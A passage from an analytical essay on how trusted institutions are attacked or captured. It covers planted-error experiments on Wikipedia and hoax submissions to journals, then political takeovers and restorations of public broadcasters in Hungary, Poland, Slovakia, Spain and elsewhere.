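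All three teams added text where coverage was thin. The chemistry topics had no articles, only nine Irish Supreme Court cases had one, and the city pages were fairly short. The trials suggest that the best target for an attacker is a neglected page on a trusted site. Improving that page would make a planted paragraph less likely to change readers' minds, though it would also add to the site's reputation. Quality might then reduce the reward for an attack as well as its chance of success. But none of the trials tested a change to the opening sentence of a long and popular article, which could influence readers more than adding two paragraphs further down.

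No team put the same text on an unknown website for comparison. The trials also cannot separate the effect of people's trust in Wikipedia from the effect of its place at the top of search results. The statements they tested were true, and a chemist or a judge may well recognise a false one.

### Planting errors on purpose

Planting errors lets researchers directly measure the share that succeed, *p*, because they know exactly how many there were, which they wouldn't know from records of real attacks. But the researchers also decide how many errors to plant, so these tests cannot show whether a better reputation attracts more attacks.

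In 2003 an IBM study found that editors usually repaired vandalism on Wikipedia extremely quickly, according to doc.surf's *Reliability of Wikipedia*. Plausible falsehoods are harder to spot than vandalism, which is often obvious. In 2004 the communications researcher Alexander Halavais inserted 13 errors into Wikipedia articles, expecting some to last, and editors removed all of them within hours. But he had used a single account, and Wikipedia publishes each account's edit history, so anyone who noticed one error could easily find the other twelve.

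In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P.D. Magnus describes a test designed to avoid this problem. Magnus added small false claims to articles about dead philosophers from different internet addresses, waited 48 hours and then deleted any that were left. Editors had corrected between a third and a half of them within that time. Editors corrected all of Halavais's errors, and the contrast suggests that much of Wikipedia's speed comes from checking a known offender's other edits, which helps less against someone who uses many accounts.

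Magnus repeated the test fifteen years later and found "surprisingly similar results", although both Wikipedia and the community maintaining it had changed (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, 2023). The samples were small, and Magnus calls the original methods crude. The English edition had become more reliable over those years, but apparently without getting much better at catching small falsehoods within two days. Its reliability must also depend on other things, such as better sourcing and corrections that take longer than two days.

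Real hoaxes show how slow that correction can be. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) recounts that in 2005 the journalist John Seigenthaler discovered a Wikipedia biography linking him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. It had been online for about four months. In 2008 a 17-year-old student edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". According to Wikipedia's account, this private joke lasted six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and books from university presses. Wikipedia later cited one of those newspapers as a source, and by then an editor checking the claim would have found published support for it.

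These cases are famous because they lasted so long, so they can't be used to estimate how often hoaxes survive. They do show that 48 hours is too short a test. Many volunteers watch the list of recent changes, but a false claim they miss may stay up until a reader happens to recognize the error.

Wikipedia's rules treat planted errors as vandalism whatever the motive, with good reason. The tests mislead readers who never agreed to take part, use up unpaid volunteers' time, and may encourage imitators when the results are published. Magnus limited the harm by planting trivial claims about people long dead and removing any that editors hadn't. The legal trial avoided most of these problems by adding only accurate articles, and it had approval from the ethics boards of two universities.

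Ethical limits on what researchers can test may also make Wikipedia's defences look weaker than they are on contested subjects. Editors may have little reason to check a trivial claim about a dead philosopher closely, whereas a false claim about a living politician would attract opponents at once.

A defence can also be too strict. Hinnosaar and colleagues added accurate text to Wikipedia in four languages, most of it translated from the Spanish edition. Editors of the Dutch edition deleted every addition within 24 hours, while 93% of the text added to the German, French and Italian editions was still there about four months later. The Dutch edition would have done very well on a test that only planted errors, even though its editors were also rejecting accurate text. A fair test of defences needs to measure how much accurate text is rejected as well as how many errors get through.

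### A fake paper for 304 journals

The largest test of this kind on scientific journals is *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), by the journalist John Bohannon. He sent versions of the same fake paper to 304 open-access journals, which let anyone read their papers for free and, in this sample, charged authors a fee. He used invented names from invented African institutions. The paper reported that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. Any competent reviewer should have noticed that the paper's own graph contradicted its claim that larger doses had a larger effect, and that the cells used for comparison had not received the same treatment as the others.

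The paper was accepted by 157 journals and rejected by 98. Another 29 journals seemed to be defunct, and 20 were still considering it. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the paper's scientific problems, and in 16 of those cases the editor accepted it anyway.

Bohannon drew the journals from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which is meant to include only legitimate titles, and from the librarian Jeffrey Beall's blacklist of suspected "predatory" publishers, which take authors' fees and provide little or no review. Among journals that reached a decision, 45% of those in the directory accepted the paper, compared with 82% of those on the blacklist. Reputation was therefore a useful but unreliable guide. Some journals owned by the well-known publishers Elsevier and Sage also accepted the paper. *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that critics had accused of lax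 standards, reviewed it carefully and rejected it.

Many scientists objected that Bohannon had not tested any subscription journals. Without them, the results cannot show whether open access was to blame. A journal that earns a fee for each paper it publishes has a reason to accept bad ones, but subscription journals may accept them for other reasons. The biologist David Roos told Bohannon that subscription journals would probably have done just as badly.

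Later tests have filled part of this gap. For *Predatory journals recruit fake editor* (2017), Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues invented a scientist with false degrees and no editorial experience, and applied in that name to join the editorial boards of 360 journals. The fake editor won a place at 40 of the 120 journals from Beall's blacklist, 8 of the 120 from the open-access directory, and none of the 120 from a commercial index of journals with official impact factors, which includes many subscription titles. This is a rare experiment on takeover, since editors help decide what a journal publishes. Some of the better journals may ignore unsolicited applications, but that would also keep out an impostor.

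So the better-regarded journals did resist more of the fakes. But the pattern is strongest for crude fakes, and part of it is circular, because Beall blacklisted publishers he suspected of this kind of carelessness. Reviewers at good journals also miss subtler errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) gave reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, papers that each contained nine major planted errors. On the first paper, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average. This suggests that top journals are better at stopping papers that are bad throughout than at finding every error in a plausible one. It doesn't mean the *BMJ* would have published two-thirds of such papers, because several reviewers together should catch more errors than one does, and an editor can reject a paper for a single serious flaw.

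### What a patient attacker can do

In 2017 and 2018 Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 hoax papers for journals in gender studies and related fields, several of them well regarded. Their first attempts were crude, and journals rejected them. They then studied the fields more closely, wrote papers that fitted in better and revised them in response to reviewers' comments. By the time they went public, journals had accepted seven. They had to stop early because one published paper, about dog parks, had attracted ridicule online and questions from reporters. The project shows how much a test's result can depend on the attacker's willingness to learn from failure, but it had no control group, so it cannot show that these fields are more gullible than others.

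Most of the experiments allow only one attempt. Bohannon's figure of 45% for journals in the directory is the chance of success at a single journal, but an author whose paper is rejected can send it to another. If each decision were independent, three tries would give an 83% chance of at least one acceptance. Paper mills can routinely resubmit this way. At the rates Magnus found, someone who adds ten false claims to Wikipedia from ten accounts can expect at least five to survive the first two days.

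Real attackers also contest deletions. When an editor deleted one of Magnus's false claims, Magnus left it deleted. A determined partisan would restore it, cite a friendly newspaper and bring allies to the discussion page. Over several years, the same person could build a record of useful edits and stand for election as an administrator. No ethics board would approve an experiment that did this to a working encyclopedia.

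A test that uses harmless errors could give a captured institution a good score. The administrators who controlled Croatian Wikipedia had no reason to protect a wrong date in an article about a philosopher. They might have corrected it as quickly as anyone else while blocking editors who challenged their version of the Second World War.

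## Public broadcasters compared across countries

Governments keep trying to take over national broadcasters, with varying success, so researchers can look for what the broadcasters that stay independent have in common. But good broadcasters, protective laws and restrained politicians tend to occur in the same countries, so it is hard to tell which of them keeps a broadcaster independent.

### Judging independence by who keeps the top job

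A broadcaster's legal independence is easy to look up, but its actual independence depends on thousands of unrecorded newsroom decisions. In *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, the political scientist Chris Hanretty (2009) therefore infers actual independence from turnover among chief executives, a method borrowed from economists who study central banks.

The independence score is *1 − (T + V)/2*. *T* is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays, and *V* is the share of changes of government that led to a new chief executive within six months. If chief executives stay five years on average (*T* = 0.2) and one change of government in four leads to a new chief executive within six months (*V* = 0.25), the score is 0.775.

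Hanretty scored 36 broadcasters in democracies, using the careers of 266 chief executives. Italy's Rai and France's public television each count twice because the laws governing them changed. Switzerland's broadcaster scored highest, at 0.96, the BBC scored 0.89, and Bulgaria's national television scored lowest, at 0.27.

A chief executive may last because politicians leave the broadcaster alone, or because the broadcaster never annoys them. Hanretty thinks compliant executives rarely explain long tenures, since only 12 of the 266 chief executives stayed for more than twelve years, but a compliant executive need not stay that long. Opinion polls provide an outside check on the scores, and most are consistent with them. In Britain 42% of people thought the BBC was independent of the government, while in France, where public television scored 0.72, only 22% thought the media in general were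 independent of political interests. Rai is an exception, since only 4% of Italians in a 1988 survey placed it "outside of politics", yet its score for 1975 to 1993 was a respectable 0.81. If parties agree to share out a broadcaster's jobs, its chief executive may stay for years without being independent.

### Law and professional news

Hanretty measured legal protection on a scale from 0 to 1, giving points for rules that make it hard for politicians to choose, reward or punish a broadcaster's leaders. A board scores higher, for example, if its members serve more than six years and nobody can dismiss them. A licence fee that rises automatically scores higher than an annual grant from parliament. The broadcasters' scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.82.

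Hanretty used each country's 1975 newspaper circulation per head to measure how professional its journalism was. Hanretty reasoned that a large news market supports press agencies and journalists' associations, which develop shared rules about fair reporting.

Legal protection and newspaper circulation both predicted independence. Together with an adjustment for the inflated newspaper circulation of communist countries, they accounted for just over half of the variation between broadcasters. Moving from the weakest legal protection in the sample to the strongest was associated with a rise of about 0.28 in independence, the difference between Portugal's broadcaster and Austria's. Doubling newspaper circulation was associated with a rise of about 0.09. The distance between a country's political parties made no detectable difference.

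Hanretty argues that law and professional news limit political interference in different ways. Politicians interfere when they expect to get better coverage by doing so. Replacing hostile journalists with friendly ones will achieve this if journalists are partisans, but if they all follow the same strict rules, the replacements will produce much the same bulletin. Professional news therefore reduces the motive to interfere, which lowers the number of attempts (*A* in the formula *S = A × p*). Law lowers the share of attempts that succeed (*p*), because a minister who cannot dismiss the board or cut the budget has little to threaten the broadcaster with.

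If this is right, one kind of quality makes an institution less attractive to attack, even though a good reputation makes it more attractive. The scores leave out failed attempts, so they can't be used to test the two routes separately. Hanretty's evidence for the routes comes from histories of six European broadcasters. Broadcasters in large news markets adopted press agencies' house style and learned from journalists' associations. Those in small markets had less experience to draw on, and politicians interfered more.

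The link between law and independence comes partly from the way Hanretty measured them. Long terms of office raise a broadcaster's score for legal protection, and they also lengthen the careers from which Hanretty infers independence. A broadcaster whose chief executives left at times unrelated to politics would score 0.85 for independence if they left every five years, but about 0.63 if they left every two. Rai's independence score fell from 0.81 to 0.42 after a 1993 law gave its board two-year terms. If each new board brought in a new chief executive, shorter terms alone could account for roughly half of the fall.

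Hanretty also worries that politicians who respect a broadcaster may both pass protective laws and leave it alone, in which case the laws themselves have no effect. Hanretty replies that only three legal changes in the sample made interference easier, and that each had an explanation other than a wish to interfere. Australia and New Zealand abolished licence fees that had become too small to be worth collecting, and Italian legislators expected the 1993 law to be temporary. This is some evidence that politicians were not weakening laws in order to interfere, but it doesn't rule out that politicians who already respected a broadcaster strengthened them.

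### Counting controlled outlets

The State Media Monitor, an annual survey from the Media and Journalism Research Center, which Dragomir directs, covers both dictatorships and democracies. *Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025) classed 512 of 606 state and public media outlets, or 84.5%, as captured or controlled. *Independent by Exception* (Dragomir, 2026) classed 493 of 588, or 83.8%, as captured or controlled.

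State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* sets out three criteria for classifying outlets. The state controls an outlet's funding if it provides at least half of the budget. It controls governance if it owns most of the outlet or appoints most of the board on political grounds. It has editorial control if journalists cannot make their own decisions about coverage. Combinations of the three produce seven categories. An outlet counts as independent if the state has no editorial control, whatever its funding or governance, and the Monitor calls editorial control the hardest criterion to assess.

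The 85% includes many outlets that authoritarian states own and set up to promote the government, so it isn't the share of good institutions that governments have captured. According to State Media Monitor's *Methodology*, a statute that gives an outlet a propaganda mission is top-tier evidence of editorial control. But such an outlet is serving its stated purpose, so it doesn't count as captured. The list also includes ordinary private companies only when the state has captured them, and without those companies the 2025 figure would be 83%.

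State Media Monitor's *Global Study* gives the headline result of each edition:

| Edition | Outlets | Not independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 546 | nearly 80% |
| 2022 | 595 | about 84% |
| 2023 | 592 | about 83% |
| 2024 | 601 | over 84% |
| 2025 | 606 | 85% |
| 2026 | 588 | 83.8% |

Most of the rise came in 2022, when the Monitor added six countries and changed how it counted outlets in a few others. The fall in 2026 is equally doubtful, because among the 574 outlets in both of the last two editions, Dragomir counted 92 independent ones each time. Six in Europe gained independence and six elsewhere lost it. Outside Europe, the share that was not independent rose every year, from 90.6% in 2022 to 92.5% in 2026. Changes to the list may explain part of that rise too, since all eight African outlets that the Monitor added in 2026 were state-controlled.

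Expert judgements can also be unstable. The Monitor upgraded Indonesia's two public broadcasters to independent in 2025, citing experienced new board members and digital projects, and downgraded both a year later. Its published methodology does not describe any test of whether two experts working separately would classify an outlet the same way. An expert who knows that a government is authoritarian may assume that its broadcaster is not independent, which would exaggerate the link between democracy and independence.

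The classification can also fail to reflect a severe loss of funding. Dragomir and Jasin described PBS, the American public television network, as "effectively shuttered" after it lost its federal funding, but the 2026 edition lists it as independent. Both descriptions could be fair, since a broadcaster can keep its editorial freedom but lose the money it needs to use it.

### Public media and disinformation

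Strong public broadcasters might also protect the rest of a country's information ecosystem. Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to online disinformation*, compared 18 Western democracies on seven features that might limit people's exposure to deliberate falsehoods online. The features were strong public broadcasting, low populism, low polarisation, trust in news, news sources that most people share, little use of social media for news, and a small online media market, where people who spread falsehoods for money have less to gain. Northern European countries were in a resilient group, while Southern Europe and the United States were more vulnerable.

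These features tend to occur together, so their separate effects are hard to measure. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* extended the comparison to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Across 20 European countries, those with stronger public broadcasting were less exposed to disinformation, with a correlation of −0.57. The link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the other features. Public broadcasting may still make a difference, since 20 countries are too few to separate so many overlapping influences.

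The extension also argues that trusting the news makes people more vulnerable when the media are captured. Poland had the highest trust of the four added countries, and the original framework counted this trust as resilience even though the governing party controlled the public broadcaster. The argument is plausible, but the paper's statistics seem to show the opposite. Higher values on its capture scale mean freer media, so its results imply that trust is most strongly associated with lower exposure where capture is worst. This may be because the study measures perceived exposure, and people who believe a captured broadcaster will not report that it misled them.

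### What audiences think

The Reuters Institute's *Do people think public service news is good for their country?* (2026) covers 26 countries. On average, 37% of people said public service news had a positive effect on life in their country and 22% said it had a negative one. The positive share minus the negative share ranged from +48 points in Norway to −23 in Serbia. Opinion was favourable overall in 18 countries, roughly balanced in the Czech Republic, Poland and the UK, and unfavourable in Italy, Croatia, France, Slovakia and Serbia.

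People on the left were usually the most favourable in their views of public broadcasters. In Finland the balance of opinion was +63 on the left and +18 on the right, and in the UK it was +18 and −36. Italy was the only country where the left was much more negative than the right, at −20, after changes at Rai that many saw as tightening political control. Across all countries, 71% of people with a negative view objected to influence by politicians or other interests.

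Public opinion is still a poor measure of capture. Views of public service news are evenly divided in the Czech Republic, where Dragomir and Jasin found that public television had so far resisted political control. The survey does indicate how useful a broadcaster might be to someone who captured it. On that basis Norway's should be a tempting target, yet it had the second-highest independence score in Hanretty's data. This is only weak evidence against the idea that public esteem is enough to bring about capture, because capture also destroys esteem, so a broadcaster that was popular until a government took it over would appear in the survey as unpopular.

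### Wealth and stable democracy

Norway is also rich and well governed, and countries like it may produce both good broadcasters and restrained politicians without either causing the other. This could explain most of the Monitor's global pattern. In 2026 Europe had 59 of the 95 independent outlets, while Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, and Eurasia together had six independent outlets out of 290. Wealth and good governance could also explain why public broadcasting and resilience to disinformation go together.

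Hanretty's findings are more convincing because the sample contains only democracies, some of them neither rich nor long established. Chile's public television scored 0.89, the same as the BBC, and Estonia's scored 0.82, while Rai, in much richer Italy, scored only 0.42 after 1993. Within Bulgaria, national radio scored twice as high as national television.

But Hanretty did not control for national income, and newspaper circulation in 1975 must partly reflect wealth and education. The statistics therefore cannot show that professional journalism protected public broadcasters, and the evidence for that claim comes from the six histories. The evidence that law protected them is somewhat stronger, because newspaper circulation roughly controls for wealth. However, when Hanretty added party polarisation and a measure of how free each country's public services were from political interference,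 the estimated effect of law shrank by about a fifth, and the probability of seeing an effect that large by chance rose from 2% to 9%.

Comparing broadcasters within one country removes much of the problem. The Monitor classed one of Spain's regional broadcasters as state-controlled in 2022 and eight of the 15 by 2025. Dragomir and Jasin attribute much of the change to regional governments run by the conservative Partido Popular, which tightened their hold on broadcasters. Spain was still a rich democracy, so national wealth and democracy were evidently not enough to protect those eight. It is harder to say whether better laws or more professional newsrooms would have been enough, because Dragomir and Jasin do not compare how well the eight and the other seven were protected beforehand.

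## Public broadcasters before and after political intervention

Comparing the same broadcaster before and after a change of government is closer than comparing different broadcasters, because the news market, the audience and most of the staff stay the same in the weeks around an election. Hungary is the fullest case, since one government captured its public broadcaster after 2010 and another dismantled it in 2026.

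### Hungary under Orbán

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election with two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution. DW's *Hungary public media reform begins with black screen apology* (2026) describes what followed. The government overhauled the media laws, created a new regulator and filled its key bodies with supporters. In 2011 most independent journalists at the public outlets lost their jobs or left. The government later gathered public television, radio and the national news agency, MTI, under a holding organisation called MTVA.

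This structure separated legal responsibility from real power. Duna Média was officially the public broadcaster, but MTVA employed the staff and controlled the budget and assets, according to Komarova's *Hungary* (2026), written for a coalition of press-freedom groups. The law still required balanced reporting, and the regulator's Media Council was formally autonomous. But Fidesz had nominated every member of the council, according to *Hungary 2026* (2026) by CMPF, a media research centre at the European University Institute. Opposition politicians virtually disappeared from the public channels. Krisztina Balogh, a former television reporter, recalled an order to find a doctor who would say on camera that migrants spread disease, according to Reuters' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026).

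Orbán's allies also bought up private media. In November 2018 they donated more than 476 outlets to a single foundation, KESMA, so the government no longer had to bargain with each one. In Besley and Prat's model, that bargaining is what makes silencing the press expensive. State advertising then helped fund the outlets. The main public news channel, M1, still had a distinct use because, according to CJR's *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?* (2026), it reached rural areas where fewer people were online and Orbán's support was strongest.

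Hungary fell from 23rd to 74th in the Reporters Without Borders press freedom index between 2010 and 2026, though Orbán's government denied putting pressure on the media.

### News that follows the winner

On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Orbán ally, won a two-thirds majority. M1's coverage changed before the new government took office or altered any law. The think tank Republikon found that the channel's evening news had overwhelmingly favoured Orbán before the election but was more balanced a week after it, with a wider range of voices. Staff at MTI revolted against their news director and demanded impartiality. When Magyar visited MTVA three days after the vote and called it a "factory of lies", employees applauded.

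The same people were working under the same laws, so many of them had presumably been adapting to whoever held power. Any broadcaster would give a landslide winner more airtime, which may explain part of the change at M1 but not the revolt at MTI.

In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (2012), Ruben Durante and Brian Knight studied Rai, Italy's public broadcaster, around the 2001 election, when power passed from the centre-left to Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right coalition. They measured how long politicians from each side spoke on the news and used voter surveys to find out which news programmes people preferred. News on public television moved to the right. Some left-leaning viewers switched from the main public channel to Rai 3, where the left kept its influence, while right-leaning viewers became more likely to watch public television. This switching offset part of the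 change in what people saw.

Viewers can switch only if they notice the slant and have something else to watch. Italy's move to digital television, between 2008 and 2012, gave viewers about ten times as many free channels. It was already widely known that Berlusconi controlled most of the older ones. Among digital users, the audience for those older channels fell by 19% between the 2008 and 2010 elections, and the switch reduced the vote share of Berlusconi's coalition by an estimated 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points. The loss was larger in towns with older and less educated voters, and came mostly from former supporters not voting. By the same estimates, at least 30% of digital users had not filtered out the bias in the previous 16 years. These figures suggest that a captured channel can influence people who know who controls it, but they do not measure the effect of capturing Rai alone, because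 much of the influence came through Berlusconi's private channels.

Viewers have even less chance of noticing an omission. *Panem et circenses* used transcripts of more than 20,000 hours of Italian television news to study political influence during the 2011 financial crisis, when Berlusconi was prime minister. It found a significant shift in coverage, which it interprets as removing political news to win electoral support. To discount this bias, viewers would first have to know which stories were missing.

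There is no comparable estimate of how public television affected votes in Hungary or Poland. Only 22% of Hungarians trusted most news most of the time in 2025, the lowest share of any country surveyed. But the question covered all media, and people on each side largely chose outlets that suited their politics. Fidesz won three more elections after capturing the broadcaster, then lost the fourth badly. Control of M1 evidently did not guarantee victory, but the results cannot show how many votes it brought.

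### Safeguards that a majority can repeal

Poland's Law and Justice party captured public broadcasting faster than Orbán did in Hungary. It took office in November 2015, and by early January 2016 a new law had ended the terms of the managers of public television and radio and let the treasury minister appoint their successors. In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament could not exclude from appointments the broadcasting council, which had a constitutional role in protecting the public interest in the media. By then the new managers had been in place for almost a year, and parliament had created another body, with a governing-party majority, to appoint managers. TVP, the national television broadcaster, became "synonymous with government propaganda", according to Jasin's *When the Ballot Box Becomes a Broadcast Booth*, an analysis based on State Media Monitor data.

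In July 2023, Slovakia's parliament abolished the licence fee that partly funded the public broadcaster, RTVS, and tied its funding to a percentage of GDP, which led to a cut of €55 million. Robert Fico returned as prime minister that October. JURIST's *Slovakia parliament approves controversial law to restructure public broadcaster* (2024) reports that his majority in the next parliament voted in June 2024 to replace RTVS with a new broadcaster, STVR, while opposition members walked out. Because the new institution needed new managers, the government did not have to find grounds for dismissing the old ones. Many of the replacements had ties to the nationalist party in the coalition, whose leader openly wanted "state television". The Monitor had already classed RTVS as captured, so the government was tightening control of a weak institution rather than capturing a healthy one.

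Right-wing populists are not the only politicians who do this, as Spain shows. Parliament used to need a two-thirds vote to appoint the board of the national broadcaster, RTVE, so the main parties had to agree. In October 2024 the centre-left government lowered the requirement to a simple majority. The conservative government of the Madrid region removed the same safeguard from its own broadcaster.

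| Takeover | Safeguard | How the government removed it | Time after taking office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hungary, 2010–11** | Regulator independent of the government; duty of balance | New laws, loyal appointees, departure of journalists | About a year |
| **Poland, 2015–16** | Fixed terms; broadcasting council's role in appointments | Law ending the terms and moving appointments to a minister | About seven weeks |
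| **Slovakia, 2023–24** | Existing managers' terms | Law replacing the whole institution | About eight months |
| **Spain, 2024** | Two-thirds vote for board members | Law lowering the threshold | About eleven months |

All these safeguards rested at least partly on ordinary laws, so the majority they were meant to restrain could repeal them. Even a two-thirds requirement offers little protection if a simple majority can remove it. Hanretty's data contained no clear case of a government weakening a law in order to interfere, but these newer cases are examples. Laws may restrain politicians who are willing to work within them but do little to stop a majority prepared to rewrite them.

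European law is harder for one country's parliament to repeal. The European Media Freedom Act requires EU members to protect the independence of public broadcasters and to prevent political interference in appointing and dismissing their managers. Its main provisions began to apply in August 2025, after all four takeovers. Orbán's government asked the EU's top court to annul the act, and governing parties in the Czech Republic have opposed the national law needed to implement it. In *Growing threats to media pluralism and the independence of the media*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, Grippo (2026) welcomes the act but notes that it does nothing for countries outside the EU.

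### Taking a broadcaster back

A new government that inherits a captured broadcaster can either leave the previous government's loyalists in charge until their terms end or remove them early, which is the method that made the capture possible. Long terms, which earn points on Hanretty's scale of legal protection, protect loyalists as much as they protect independent managers.

According to Serdült's *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia* (2026), three members of parliament from Magyar's party submitted a 54-page bill on 12 June 2026, a route that avoided wider consultation. Parliament passed it eleven days later by 145 votes to 39, with only Fidesz and its partner party opposed (Népszava, *Elfogadta az Országgyűlés a médiatörvény módosítását, csak a Fidesz-KDNP képviselői nem támogatták*, 2026). The law ended the terms of the Media Council's members and the public broadcaster's executives. It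 also dissolved MTVA and created two companies, MRTV for radio and television and MTI for the news agency.

At 4 p.m. on 7 July, M1 replaced its programmes with a black screen and a written apology for years of lying. The channel returned just under four hours later with a film satirising Stalinist propaganda, but its news service stayed off the air and came back gradually with new editors. Most of the senior news editors lost their posts. According to ARTICLE 19, Tisza's manifesto had promised to suspend public news until reforms were in place, so voters had some warning. Orbán called the restructuring a step in "the Tisza Party's tyranny".

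That charge is hard to take seriously from the person who built the old system, but independent critics had a related worry. The bill put the culture minister in charge of public media for the interim period, according to Reuters' *Hungary’s Tisza party submits bill to overhaul public media* (2026). The Committee to Protect Journalists warned in *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) that the opportunity would be wasted if one party's control replaced another's. Serdült thought an independent broadcaster could grow out of the new structure, but that some of the structure's rules remained open to abuse. The International Press Institute was more positive. In *Hungary* (2026), it regretted the lack of consultation but accepted the case for moving fast, and described the law as an effort to restore the rule of law.

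Under the permanent arrangements, the government does give up some power. *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting* (Sorbán, 2026) describes a new supervisory board with nine members. The governing party and the opposition each nominate three members for four years, and professional media organisations nominate three for five years. The government therefore cannot fill a majority of the seats, whereas Fidesz had filled the whole Media Council. But parties still nominate six members, and if they agreed to share out jobs, as Italian parties long did at Rai, they could outvote the professionals. Tisza also has enough parliamentary seats to change the law again.

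The choice of a chief executive was an early test of the board's independence. In November 2026 the board interviewed 14 of 27 applicants in public hearings and picked Attila Kert by six votes to one (Bicsérdi-Fülöp, 2026, *Kert Attila lesz a közmédia vezetője*). Kert had advised a working group on media policy with links to Tisza. The board's chair, Judit Bayer, said that only systematic cooperation with a party in pursuit of shared interests would have ruled a candidate out, and that Kert's explanation had fully reassured the board. Bayer also cited Kert's management experience and sounder financial plan. An open competition is a clear improvement on Orbán's system, but a board anxious to prove its independence might have avoided a candidate with a connection to Tisza.

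Kert's appointment has no fixed term, according to *Kert Attila lett a közmédia új vezérigazgatója* (Molnár, 2026). Politicians therefore cannot replace an awkward director by waiting for a contract to expire. How much this protects Kert depends on how hard it is to dismiss someone on an open-ended contract.

Poland's reformers had a weaker legal position. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto any new media law. A week later the culture minister used company law to dismiss the heads of public television, radio and the news agency, bypassing the appointments body the previous government had set up. TVP's news channel went off the air. Duda vetoed funding for the broadcasters, and the minister put them into liquidation, which let the new managers keep running them. Even some opponents of the old TVP doubted that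 this was legal. Jasin calls the transition rocky but sees a clear intention to make journalism the priority again.

Slovenia took a slower route. After the 2022 election, its new government changed the public broadcasting law to give civil society a larger role in appointing the broadcaster's board, and by 2024 the Monitor had reclassified the broadcaster as independent. Slovenia's case suggests a way to tell restoration from a second takeover: look at what the new government can still do to the broadcaster after the reform. By that test, Hungary's government has given up control over most appointments to its broadcaster but kept control of its funding.

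Even a well-designed law cannot quickly bring back an audience. Gábor Polyák, a professor of media law in Budapest, told CJR that Magyar would have to replace everyone on screen and find journalists willing to represent a distrusted institution. Those journalists would need to believe they could refuse political pressure without losing their jobs. Polyák suggested judging the results at the local elections in three years.

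### Cutting off the money

A government can also weaken a broadcaster without appointing anyone. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to the television network PBS, the radio network NPR and hundreds of local stations. Congress had long approved this money two years in advance to keep politicians from using the annual budget to punish unwelcome coverage. The safeguard failed because Congress could take back money it had approved. The corporation began to close the following month, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

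President Donald Trump had accused both networks of bias, but the cut gave the government no control over what they broadcast. Federal money provided only about 15% of PBS's revenue, but many small rural stations depended on it far more. The cut therefore did the most harm in places with few other sources of local news.

The Czech dispute is about who controls public broadcasters' funding, not yet about the amount. CMPF's *The Czech Republic 2026* (2026) reports that the licence fee rose in May 2025 after a two-decade freeze. Andrej Babiš's government, formed after the October election, then announced that it would abolish the fee and fund the public broadcasters directly from the state budget, perhaps from 2027. The amount could stay the same at first, but broadcasters would have to ask politicians for money every year. A later government could cut their funding without changing editorial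 rules, as Slovakia's history shows. Czech public television had resisted political control before the announcement, so it is a better test than RTVS of whether a sound newsroom can survive the loss of secure funding.

In late 2025, Lithuania's governing coalition moved both to freeze the budget of the public broadcaster, LRT, and to make its director general easier to dismiss. Thousands of people protested in Vilnius in December. A broadcaster's loyal supporters can take to the streets when a government threatens its director, but a budget freeze does its damage slowly and is harder to rally against.

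Funding is also the weak point in Hungary's restoration. The 2027 budget cuts public media funding by 43%, from 141 billion forints in 2026 to 80 billion. Some of the old spending was hard to defend. Kert wants to give up many expensive sports rights, and the government has ordered an audit. But Kert has also said that the broadcaster might have to cut 500 jobs. Komarova argues that any cut should follow from a clear definition of the broadcaster's role and an objective assessment of what that role costs. Otherwise, the cuts may leave too few journalists to produce the independent news the government wants.

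The same method can undo a capture. Magyar's government dismantled the central office that had directed state advertising to friendly outlets. Polyák estimates that only about half a dozen right-wing outlets could break even in a competitive market. Within weeks of the election, the largest private channel, TV2, dismissed its news director and dropped its main news programme. Much of Orbán's private media evidently depended on political favour and had built little audience loyalty to sustain it otherwise.

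### Whether public trust protects a broadcaster

The BBC scored high for independence in Hanretty's data, but it still faced a crisis in November 2025. A leaked memo by a former adviser on editorial standards criticised, among other things, a documentary that had joined two separate parts of Trump's 6 January 2021 speech. The edit made his words sound more like a direct call for violence. The director general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned within days, and in December Trump sued the BBC for up to $10 billion.

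The mistake was real, and a less trusted broadcaster might have survived it more easily because fewer people would have expected better. In that sense, the BBC's high reputation made it easier for opponents to attack. But the government did not dismiss anyone, and the BBC kept its licence fee. Its royal charter, which sets out its purpose and funding, runs until the end of 2027, so the government's decision on renewal will be a better test of whether trust protects it. Support for the BBC also varies with people's politics, as the Reuters Institute's survey showed.

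On 8 March 2026, Swiss voters clearly rejected a proposal to cut the household broadcasting fee from 335 to 200 francs a year. In 2018 they had rejected abolishing the fee by 72% to 28%. The broadcaster's supporters had a binding vote on the broadcaster alone, which supporters elsewhere mostly lacked. Hungarians and Poles could punish a government for its treatment of public media only in elections where they also had to judge the rest of its record. The Swiss votes did not protect all of the broadcaster's income, because the government had already decided to lower the fee to 300 francs by 2029.

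Trust therefore seems to protect a broadcaster when the public has a direct say over its future, but much less when a parliamentary majority can act alone. Voters can reject a proposal against a broadcaster for reasons unrelated to trust, such as worry about regional or minority-language programmes, so the Swiss result does not measure trust alone.

### Credibility, reach or weak defences

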